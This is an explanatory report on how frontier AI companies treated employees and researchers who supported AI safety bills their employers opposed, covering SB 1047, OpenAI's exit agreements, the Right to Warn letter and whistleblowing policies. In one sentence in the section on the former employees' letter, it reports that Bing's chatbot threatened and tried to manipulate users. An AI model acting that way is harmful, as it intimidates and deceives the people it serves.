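# Pressure on AI company employees and researchers who disagree with their employers about AI safety bills

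## The bills, the companies' positions and what would count as suppressing dissent

Since 2024, employees of the few companies that train the most capable AI models have publicly backed safety bills that their employers opposed. The bills would put safety, reporting or liability duties on these companies, known as frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Critics say the companies and their allies have punished or frightened people who spoke up for such laws. When reporters asked OpenAI in 2024 how it treated whistleblowers, it replied that "rigorous debate about this technology is essential" and that its policy protects employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*.

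An employee can dissent only from a position the employer has taken, and the companies' positions have changed considerably from one bill to the next.

### The bills and who backed them

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in California in February 2024. It would have applied only to models that exceeded $100 million in cost or a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to test whether these models could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack or a highly damaging cyberattack, or make a biological weapon. A summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) also lists requirements for reasonable safeguards and third-party audits, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Developers would also have needed a way to switch off the models under their direct control, according to the Los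 Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill and Elon Musk's xAI supported it, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose history of the fight draws on anonymous supporters of the bill. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August to oppose the bill and stress its support for federal regulation. Anthropic first asked for amendments, including the removal of a proposed state body to oversee developers. It then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain, as quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at large, expensive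 models could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower Wiener bill that doesn't require audits or ban risky releases. The largest developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects some whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies on published safety protocols and incident reports. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging around published frameworks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the New York law while asking Congress for a national one. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that by September 2026 OpenAI was asking California to toughen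 a state law it had once fought.

Meanwhile the federal government was trying to stop the states. Its legal tool is preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the White House for months dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI and worked mainly on preempting state safety laws, but its tone changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the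 Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), and it required transparency and independent assessments from the biggest spenders. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override of state laws would take effect at once and never expire, while the market of private assessors meant to replace them would take years to build. OpenAI endorsed the audit provision on 15 September, the first time it had backed a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By then, a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund was spending heavily to support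 a national framework that would override state laws.

Anthropic's preference for regulation was also conditional. In October Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, and required the Commerce Department to petition a court before blocking a dangerous model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

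*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under consideration in the first days of December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, now without Obernolte's name on it, sets no binding federal safety standards.
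- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

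Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may move faster than Congress, even with Democrats taking both chambers in January.

Because the companies' positions have changed, whether an employee is dissenting depends on the date. An OpenAI engineer who argued in August 2024 for the outside audits in SB 1047 would have been defending a bill that the company opposed. The same engineer making the same case for audits in September 2026 would have agreed with Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. OpenAI could fairly reply that it had always wanted federal rules and objected in 2024 to a state writing them, but the engineer's argument would still have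 counted as dissent only in 2024.

### Disagreeing, whistleblowing, leaking and resigning

Public divergence means that an employee openly disagrees with the employer's position on a law or policy without disclosing secrets. The standard example is the employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta who signed a letter supporting SB 1047, which gave their opinion of a published bill.

Whistleblowing is reporting wrongdoing or danger, usually from inside knowledge, to a manager, a regulator or the public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, did this in 2024 when he said that Microsoft had breached safety procedure two years earlier by giving an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. Leaking is passing confidential material to outsiders, often in secret, whether or not it shows wrongdoing. Someone leaked Anthropic's draft bill to Politico.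 The source is unknown and may never have worked at Anthropic, because the company had already given the draft to lawmakers. Resigning in protest is leaving a job because of what the employer does, and saying so. Kokotajlo had also done this before he went public, so one person can fit more than one category.

The categories matter because the employer has a different complaint in each. A leaker has broken a confidence, whatever the motive. A whistleblower may have broken one for a reason that the law sometimes protects. Someone who says "my company is wrong about this bill" has disclosed only an opinion, so an employer who wants to punish that person needs a ground other than breach of confidence.

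### Why employees' views carry weight, and why employers object

In a September 2026 letter, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the newest models could do, or into whether companies kept their own safety commitments. The coalition also cited whistleblowers' accounts as a reason to legislate. Kokotajlo had made the underlying argument two years earlier, that if advanced AI is dangerous, the people building it are best placed to guard against the danger.

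The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a federal bill that would have a government centre track how far AI systems develop their successors. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it responds directly to a July 2026 statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies. This suggests that employees can influence lawmakers, but the statement is poor evidence of dissent because chief executives and co-founders also signed it.

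Employees can also provide evidence about a disputed fact. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued in the August 2024 letter that SB 1047 would drive talent out of California. That talent was largely the staff of companies like OpenAI, so when some of them publicly supported the bill, they weakened his prediction in a way that no outside campaigner could.

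Inside knowledge has limits, though. A researcher who has watched a model fail a safety test knows something valuable about that model but may know nothing about liability law or the economics of startups, and much of the fight over SB 1047 was about those two subjects. Kokotajlo himself acknowledged that the people who worry will sometimes be wrong.

Employers can object to public dissent without wanting to hide anything. Staff at these companies know trade secrets and security details, and might reveal them while arguing about a bill, for example by describing what an unreleased model did. Colleagues also write more frankly about risks when they do not expect their memos to appear in a newspaper. Companies want a single public position as well, because a legislator bargaining over a clause needs to know what the company will accept, and a lobbyist is less persuasive when the company's own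 engineers say the opposite. After the draft bill leaked, Cimino had to explain unfinished wording in public, which policy teams want to avoid.

These objections are not equally strong when an employee publicly disagrees with the company. Confidentiality barely applies to someone who reveals no secrets. The objection about trust is stronger, since some managers will feel that a public rebuke damages a team even if it contains only opinion. The wish for a single company position applies most directly, but it is also the hardest to defend when the subject is a law that binds everyone, because employees would have to give up a part in politics that they would otherwise have as citizens. A common compromise is for employees to make clear that they are speaking for themselves and not for the company.

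### When a response becomes suppression

Retaliation is a harmful act by an employer, such as firing or demotion, done because of what an employee said or reported. The hardest part is usually establishing the cause, since companies dismiss people for many reasons and a dismissal that follows a public statement may or may not result from it.

A reputational response is a public attack on a speaker's motives, funding, loyalty or competence, rather than a reply to the argument. Both sides of the debate over SB 1047 did this in 2024. Opponents said Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored the bill, had a conflict of interest because he held equity in an AI company. Supporters pointed out that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had written against the bill, had founded a billion-dollar startup with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm campaigning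 against it. Both points were relevant, since readers are entitled to know who stands to gain, but neither addressed whether the bill was good.

A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they fear the consequences of speaking, whether or not anyone has been punished. In November 2026, after signing a statement that attacked Anthropic, Hendrycks wrote that numerous AI safety groups privately agreed with it but "felt unable to sign without risking relationships or future funding" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). This is weak evidence of a chilling effect because it comes second-hand from a critic of the company, names no group, and concerns outside organisations rather than employees. It does illustrate why chilling effects are hard to study, since the people affected don't speak publicly.

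Harsh criticism of a public argument belongs in none of these categories. Wiener answered Kwon's letter by saying that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was a sharp criticism of the company's case, but OpenAI remained free to make a better one. People who try to change a law are trying to change other people's lives, and they should expect an argument. A company that lobbies against a bill is not silencing those of its staff who favour it. If strong words alone counted as suppression, so would much of the employees' criticism of their employers, which has often been strong.

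The difficulty is that power changes what words do. If a stranger online calls an engineer naive, the engineer can shrug. The same remark from an executive who decides on promotions may sound like a warning, to the engineer and to everyone else on the team. So criticism can shade into pressure when it comes from someone who controls the speaker's job, shares or legal exposure, or when a threat to one of those accompanies it. Where that line falls is a matter of evidence in each case, and four questions help to find it:

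1. What was done? A firing, a contract term, a subpoena and a rude post differ greatly in the harm they can do.
2. Was an employee or researcher the target? Much of the roughest treatment in these fights has fallen on politicians and advocacy groups. That may still frighten employees, but the link needs showing.
3. Is the motive shown or inferred? An internal message that gives the reason for a dismissal shows it. Timing alone leaves it to inference.
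4. Is there evidence that anyone fell silent? An attack can fail, and people can fall silent where no attack took place.

The dispute over Hendrycks's equity is a simple case for testing what counts as suppressing dissent. Critics publicly accused him of having a conflict of interest. He ran a nonprofit and advised xAI, which supported the bill, so he was not an employee at odds with his employer. The claim that the critics meant to discredit his lobbying is an inference, and the public account of it comes from the bill's own supporters. He gave away the equity, worth about $20 million by the same account, but he was not silenced, since he was still publicly attacking a frontier developer two years later.

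## Exit contracts, confidentiality terms and limits on publishing research

Hendrycks gave up his equity after public criticism, while people who left OpenAI before May 2024 risked losing theirs under a contract. That contract is the clearest written evidence that a frontier developer had a way to silence its staff.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests in stages as an employee stays at the company. Vested equity is pay the employee has already earned. OpenAI sent departing employees a letter saying that anyone with vested equity had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep it. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events, and employers often ask for one in exchange for severance pay.

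OpenAI's version was much stricter. Kelsey Piper, a reporter at Vox, read it and found that it barred former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. According to Piper's account, as quoted by Willison, people who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

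A typical severance deal gives the departing employee something new in return for a signature. OpenAI offered only what the person had already earned, so refusing to sign meant a loss. Because of the secrecy term, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI had no complaint or had signed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, faced a slightly different choice because his first equity had not quite vested. He says the company offered him the equity, worth close to $1 million, if he signed the exit papers, and that he refused. The blogger thezvi harshly criticizes the firing in *OpenAI #8* but concedes that the company was at least offering real payment for a signature.

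Kokotajlo had no such offer. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, and the paperwork put at risk nearly $2 million that had already vested, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In a statement that thezvi reprints, Kokotajlo wrote that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the money. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he thought the policy was unethical, and by his account the company accepted the decision.

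### The company's retreat

OpenAI backed down within about a week of Vox's first report in mid-May 2024. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

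Vox then obtained company documents signed by Altman and other senior executives, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Jason Kwon, who wrote OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 three months later, had signed a letter that stated the 60-day condition. Altman had signed papers giving the company broad power over employees' equity. Executives often sign documents without reading them closely, so the signatures don't prove that Altman's denial was false, but they do show that the terms had reached senior management.

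On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that, whether or not they had signed, it had not cancelled their vested equity and never would, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. thezvi objected that declining to enforce a promise is weaker than releasing people from it. By the end of July the company had told a group of senators that the terms were void for all current and former employees, according to a letter to Altman from the Office of Senator Warren (2024). However, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people in AI companies who want to raise concerns, notes that OpenAI did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise them.

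OpenAI's contracts may have restricted reports to regulators as well as criticism. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, in July 2024. They said the company's agreements could have penalised workers who raised concerns with federal regulators and made them waive their right to whistleblower rewards. The complaint also alleged that staff needed OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. Securities law restricts terms of this kind. The commission has not announced an outcome.

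The documents prove that OpenAI had written terms it could use to silence former employees, and that senior people approved them. They don't show that anyone kept quiet about a particular bill, and the dates make this less likely for SB 1047. The agreements were still in force when Wiener introduced the bill, but OpenAI did not publicly oppose it until August. By then OpenAI had released most of the signatories, and Kokotajlo was free to criticise the company's opposition in a public letter.

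A former employee under a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI could presumably have called SB 1047 a good bill. But they would have risked breaking that promise if they had made a common argument for such bills, which is that companies can't be trusted to test their own models.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after the memo, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking for broader commitments from the whole industry. They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it with governments. They added that until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold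 them to account, but confidentiality agreements stop employees from speaking to anyone except the company.

The letter also identified a gap in the law. Ordinary whistleblower protection covers people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. An engineer who learned in 2024 that an employer was about to release a model without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon might have had no violation to report. If SB 1047 had been in force, the engineer could have reported a violation of it. A safety bill can therefore expand what employees can safely report, even without a whistleblower clause.

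The signatories asked companies for four commitments:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and would not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support a culture of open criticism, including criticism made in public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
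4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous. His reading was harsh but had some basis. The letter said that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that once companies had an adequate anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should use it first. But it also said that until then they should stay free to go to the public, and the signatories evidently thought no adequate process existed yet. Even thezvi, who sympathised with the letter, thought this request asked a lot and was not obviously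 a good idea.

Achiam also argued that the letter put a valuable freedom at risk. He wrote that staff at the leading companies had constantly discussed in public whether AI might destroy humanity, and that their leaders had allowed and even supported this on the one condition that nobody shared confidential information. His account implies that employees could already safely disagree publicly with their employers in 2024. It does not hold for people who had left OpenAI, because their exit agreements forbade criticism even when it revealed nothing confidential.

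OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. Some readers found the signatories' specific charges thin. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted a possible explanation in the letter, which was that employees had signed agreements forbidding them to say more. That may be true, but outsiders can't check it, and someone with nothing more to reveal could say the same.

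Neel Nanda, the only current Google DeepMind employee among the signatories, said he had nothing in particular to warn about. He signed partly to make clear that the problem was not confined to OpenAI.

### What the companies' policies allow in 2026

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that contracts at Google DeepMind, Nanda's employer, contained a similar non-disparagement agreement that continued to apply after people left. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that many employees had signed it as a condition of getting the job. Dozens of staff in London joined a discussion group about the agreement, where some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Others petitioned their managers to remove it.

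Google told the Post that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the agreement after people left. It has begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee said that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose must be "to basically intimidate people". That is a guess about motive, and perhaps nobody at Google had revisited a standard contract. Still, the company could release existing staff with a single memo, as OpenAI did, and it has known since at least 2024 how the public sees such clauses.

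The reports describe staff who say they want to speak but feel unable to. Their accounts are better evidence of a chilling effect than the text of a contract would be, although the staff are anonymous and were talking about the risks of AI in general, not about bills. Some Google DeepMind employees publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024 while Google was lobbying against it, so the company's contracts did not prevent all staff from speaking publicly about the bill.

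Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, the company removed them from its standard agreements after the OpenAI affair and said it would not enforce existing ones against employees who raised safety concerns. Companies have thus made the most progress on the letter's first request, which OpenAI and Anthropic largely meet and Google partly meets.

Progress on reporting channels has been slower, and outsiders can examine only some of them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the fullest public document. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern" in good faith, and defines the latter as any concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The danger doesn't have to be illegal, so on paper the policy fills the gap that the Right to Warn signatories described. Staff can report anonymously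 through a hotline that the compliance team runs, and can go to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first.

The policy is less helpful to an employee who simply disagrees with OpenAI about a bill. An employee who tells a congressional committee that a model is unsafe is clearly raising a safety concern. It is unclear from the text whether telling the committee that OpenAI is wrong to want state laws overridden also counts as one, and if it doesn't, the policy doesn't protect that statement.

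AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged the policy the most comprehensive of any frontier developer's and found that it significantly or partially addressed eight of the group's thirteen recommendations. It also noted that the text does not make the promise of no retaliation legally binding beyond what statutes already require. American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had raised a related concern about OpenAI's earlier policy, under which employees who lost their jobs could also lose lucrative future payouts. OpenAI has promised never to take back vested equity, but unvested equity still gives staff a strong reason to avoid being fired.

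Anthropic's public policy is narrower, with rules published in December 2025 for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) described these rules as only part of a whistleblowing policy. In July 2026 Anthropic listed three internal channels: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for violations of the scaling policy. An employee who thought the scaling policy itself was too weak would apparently use the general forum, where the company does not promise anonymity.

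AIWI found in January 2026 that neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a whistleblowing policy. Google has a public code of conduct and says several internal policies cover whistleblowing. Meta discloses that it has a whistleblowing policy, but outsiders can't tell what it protects.

The companies' own descriptions of their whistleblowing policies are hard to rely on. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, asked them whether their policies protected staff who took a serious concern to regulators, journalists or civil society groups when internal channels failed. *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) shows that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most generous answer. Taken literally, that answer would nearly grant the letter's fourth request. But OpenAI's accompanying note mentioned only government agencies,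 and its 2026 policy lists media leaks as misconduct. Google DeepMind gave its answer a year before its staff protested about a contract that forbade them to criticise the company.

In the same survey, the companies selected which kinds of concern their policies covered. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not OpenAI, selected misleading statements about AI capabilities to regulators or the public, the option closest to a complaint about lobbying.

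Confidentiality terms have changed least. OpenAI (2026) says that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects, citing the importance of its technology to national security. In its survey answer, the company acknowledged that its confidentiality clauses could affect some public disclosures about safety. Its policy notes that the law in the European Union may protect staff there who go to the press in limited circumstances, such as when danger to the public is imminent. The policy has no equivalent passage for the United States, where the disputes over bills have taken place.

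### Publishing research

A company can also limit what its current researchers tell the public by deciding which of their papers to release. It can do this without threatening anyone, because an employer normally has the right to review work done on its time and with its data.

In three accounts, people who left OpenAI describe that review becoming tighter. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that there had been a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI as generally capable as people). He said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record and welcomed rigorous debate, much as it had said about the Right to Warn letter.

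Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI's leadership on how ready the company and the world were for such systems, resigned that October. He wrote that he found it hard to publish on all the subjects he cared about because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its output from so many angles. He thought some limits were reasonable in a company and had helped to write OpenAI's own, but they had become too restrictive for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. Brundage is a particularly credible witness because he understood the reasons for the rules and accused nobody of bad faith. For the same reason, his account of a careful company and a researcher who wanted more freedom to publish is weak evidence of suppression.

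In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become more guarded about releasing research on the economic harm AI might do. At least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Kwon told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading AI developer, also had to build solutions to the problems it studied. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous.

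None of the three accounts includes an example of OpenAI blocking a paper about a safety bill. Kokotajlo's is the most relevant to the legislative fights because he said lobbying staff had a say in what researchers could publish. If he was right, the people responsible for opposing a bill could also have influenced the evidence legislators saw about the risks it addressed. But he gave no example, and nobody else has confirmed his claim on the record.

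Researchers outside the companies face a similar problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought considerable control over what outside evaluators of their models can publish, because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). An evaluator usually needs the company's permission to test an unreleased model, so it has little bargaining power over such terms. Bills like the FRONTIER Act depend on independent assessments, but if a company can decide what its assessors publish, legislators may learn about a failed safety test only when the law requires someone to tell them.

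## The 2024 fight over SB 1047: what employees said and how they were answered

OpenAI argued against SB 1047 in a letter from Jason Kwon to Senator Wiener on 21 August 2024. Two former employees responded with their own letter the next day. On 9 September, more than a hundred current and former staff of the leading AI companies wrote to Governor Newsom, asking him to sign the bill. The companies' reactions to these last two letters are the most direct evidence from 2024 of how they treated people who disagreed with them about a safety bill.

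### Two former OpenAI employees answer the company

William Saunders had led work at OpenAI on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders that they had joined the company to make its systems safe. Both had since resigned because they no longer trusted it to do so.

Most of their evidence concerned OpenAI's record. They cited the exit agreements, the early release of a model in India, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology and had threatened users and tried to manipulate them. They accused the company of claiming strict internal security despite a major breach, and of firing a colleague partly for raising security concerns. They also noted that prominent safety researchers had left, including one who complained that safety had come second to "shiny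 products". They conceded that none of this had caused a catastrophe, but attributed that to the limits of existing models, not to the companies' precautions.

They linked nearly every allegation to a news report or an earlier public statement. So although the letter's title calls them whistleblowers, they revealed little new, and OpenAI could not easily have accused them of disclosing confidential information.

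Saunders and Kokotajlo wanted the bill because it would make voluntary promises mandatory. AI companies, including OpenAI, had already accepted most of its requirements in commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would require them to publish their safety protocols, and they could face consequences if they misled the public and harm followed. The bill would also protect employees who reported an unreasonable risk to California's attorney general. The two men stressed that it protected disclosures only to government officials and let companies redact sensitive details, which partly addressed employers' worries about secrets.

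In OpenAI's letter, Kwon had argued that federal agencies should handle the risk of chemical, biological or nuclear attack, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thin. He also listed federal efforts under way, including bills OpenAI had endorsed. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that those bills would neither protect whistleblowers nor stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. Congress could still override the state if it ever acted. They called Kwon's predicted exodus of talent contrived, because SB 1047 would cover any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. They did not answer his point about scarce specialists, which was probably his strongest.

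Wiener complained that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision of the bill, and he was nearly right. Kwon did object to the powers it gave the attorney general and a new Board of Frontier Models over weapons risks, but proposed no amendment.

In their angriest charge, the two men wrote that OpenAI's complaints "don't seem in good faith" and accused the company of scare tactics. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", yet he opposed a bill they considered extremely light. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had asked for specific changes and then come round to the bill. That comparison is fair, since it shows how a company with doubts could engage with a bill. Bad faith is harder to establish, because Altman had asked Congress for regulation and Kwon was also asking for federal regulation, so OpenAI can reconcile supporting regulation with opposing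 this bill.

In an interview with Fortune, Kokotajlo called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Under that plan, as he described it, AI companies would evaluate long-term risks, make voluntary commitments about what to do when models reached dangerous thresholds, and then let legislators use the results as a template.

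An OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position" and referred reporters to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). The spokesperson did not say what had been mischaracterized or answer the charges about OpenAI's record. That was evasive, but the spokesperson did not question either man's motives, loyalty or competence, and made no threat.

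Saunders kept speaking publicly, and on 17 September he told a Senate committee that the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future, more capable systems no longer existed and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources (Saunders, 2024). He doubted that the company would be ready in time. When Newsom vetoed the bill, its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, offered journalists interviews with Saunders and two other former OpenAI researchers, Cullen O'Keefe and Jeffrey Wu (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). OpenAI could not fire any of the three, so their freedom to speak is weak evidence of how freely employees still at the company could speak.

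### More than a hundred employees ask Newsom to sign

By 9 September both houses had passed the bill, and Newsom had until the end of the month to decide. The signatories of the second letter told him that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports their argument that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test for these dangers and adopt reasonable safeguards. The claim that testing was feasible carried more weight from people who worked at the companies that would have to do it than it would have from outsiders.

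Counts of the letter's signatories differ. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 and Axios around 120, both including former employees. After the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action cited more than 120 "employees at frontier AI companies", without mentioning that some had already left.

The San Francisco Standard, quoted by Tech.co, found that only 37 of the 113 signatories worked for companies that opposed the bill: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. Some of the best-known signatories were not defying an employer. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic and Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, and neither company opposed the bill by then. Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner, had already left Google.

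Some people signed anonymously. Tech.co mentions them separately from the 37 and doesn't say how many there were, so the number of employees who disagreed with their employers may be somewhat higher.

The 37 people who signed the letter were a tiny share of the staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, so it can't show what most of their colleagues thought. There are hints of wider sympathy. According to Astral Codex Ten, a poll whose wording was agreed by supporters and opponents of the bill found Californians in favour by 62 to 25 per cent, with strong support among tech workers, though most tech workers don't build frontier models. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) quotes an unnamed researcher at a top AI company who wrote that safety colleagues seemed "broadly supportive" of the bill and "annoyed" with Anthropic's request for amendments,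 but this is one person's account of what others thought.

The employers kept to their positions. Axios reported the letter alongside OpenAI's existing objection that the bill would slow innovation. Google and Meta had written to lawmakers opposing the bill weeks or months earlier. Neither Axios nor Tech.co reported that any company criticised, warned or disciplined a signatory.

Nobody has documented any punishment of the signatories. Tech.co suggested that the OpenAI employees could face retaliation from Altman, but it based this only on the exit agreements, which OpenAI had largely abandoned by then.

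The lack of any documented sanction is some evidence that no signatory was fired over the letter. Many of the names were public and reporters were closely following OpenAI's treatment of its staff that summer, so a firing would have been news. It is weaker evidence about quieter penalties, because a signatory who missed a promotion or lost a good project might never learn the reason, let alone prove it.

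According to The Markup, the bill's whistleblower clause would have let these employees tell the attorney general or the labor commissioner about any model capable of causing critical harm. The large companies focused on the testing and liability rules. They said little about the whistleblower clause, even in long letters opposing the rest of the bill, and Google declined to comment on it. Their silence doesn't mean they welcomed the protections, since few companies would want to campaign openly against whistleblowers.

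### The claim that developers could go to jail

The loudest opposition came from investors. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and gave them a form letter to send. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organised a letter warning that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". More than 130 startup founders signed it.

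The claim came from a real clause in the bill. The version before the legislature that June required developers of the largest models to certify to a new state office, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying. A false certificate could in principle have led to prison.

But perjury requires a deliberate lie. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, called the jail claim a scare tactic and wrote that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about a model's performance would not count. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agreed, listing the claim among four significant misrepresentations of the bill. To convict someone of perjury in California, a prosecutor must show the person wilfully stated something was true while knowing it was false. Prosecutors rarely bring the charge and win convictions even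 more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

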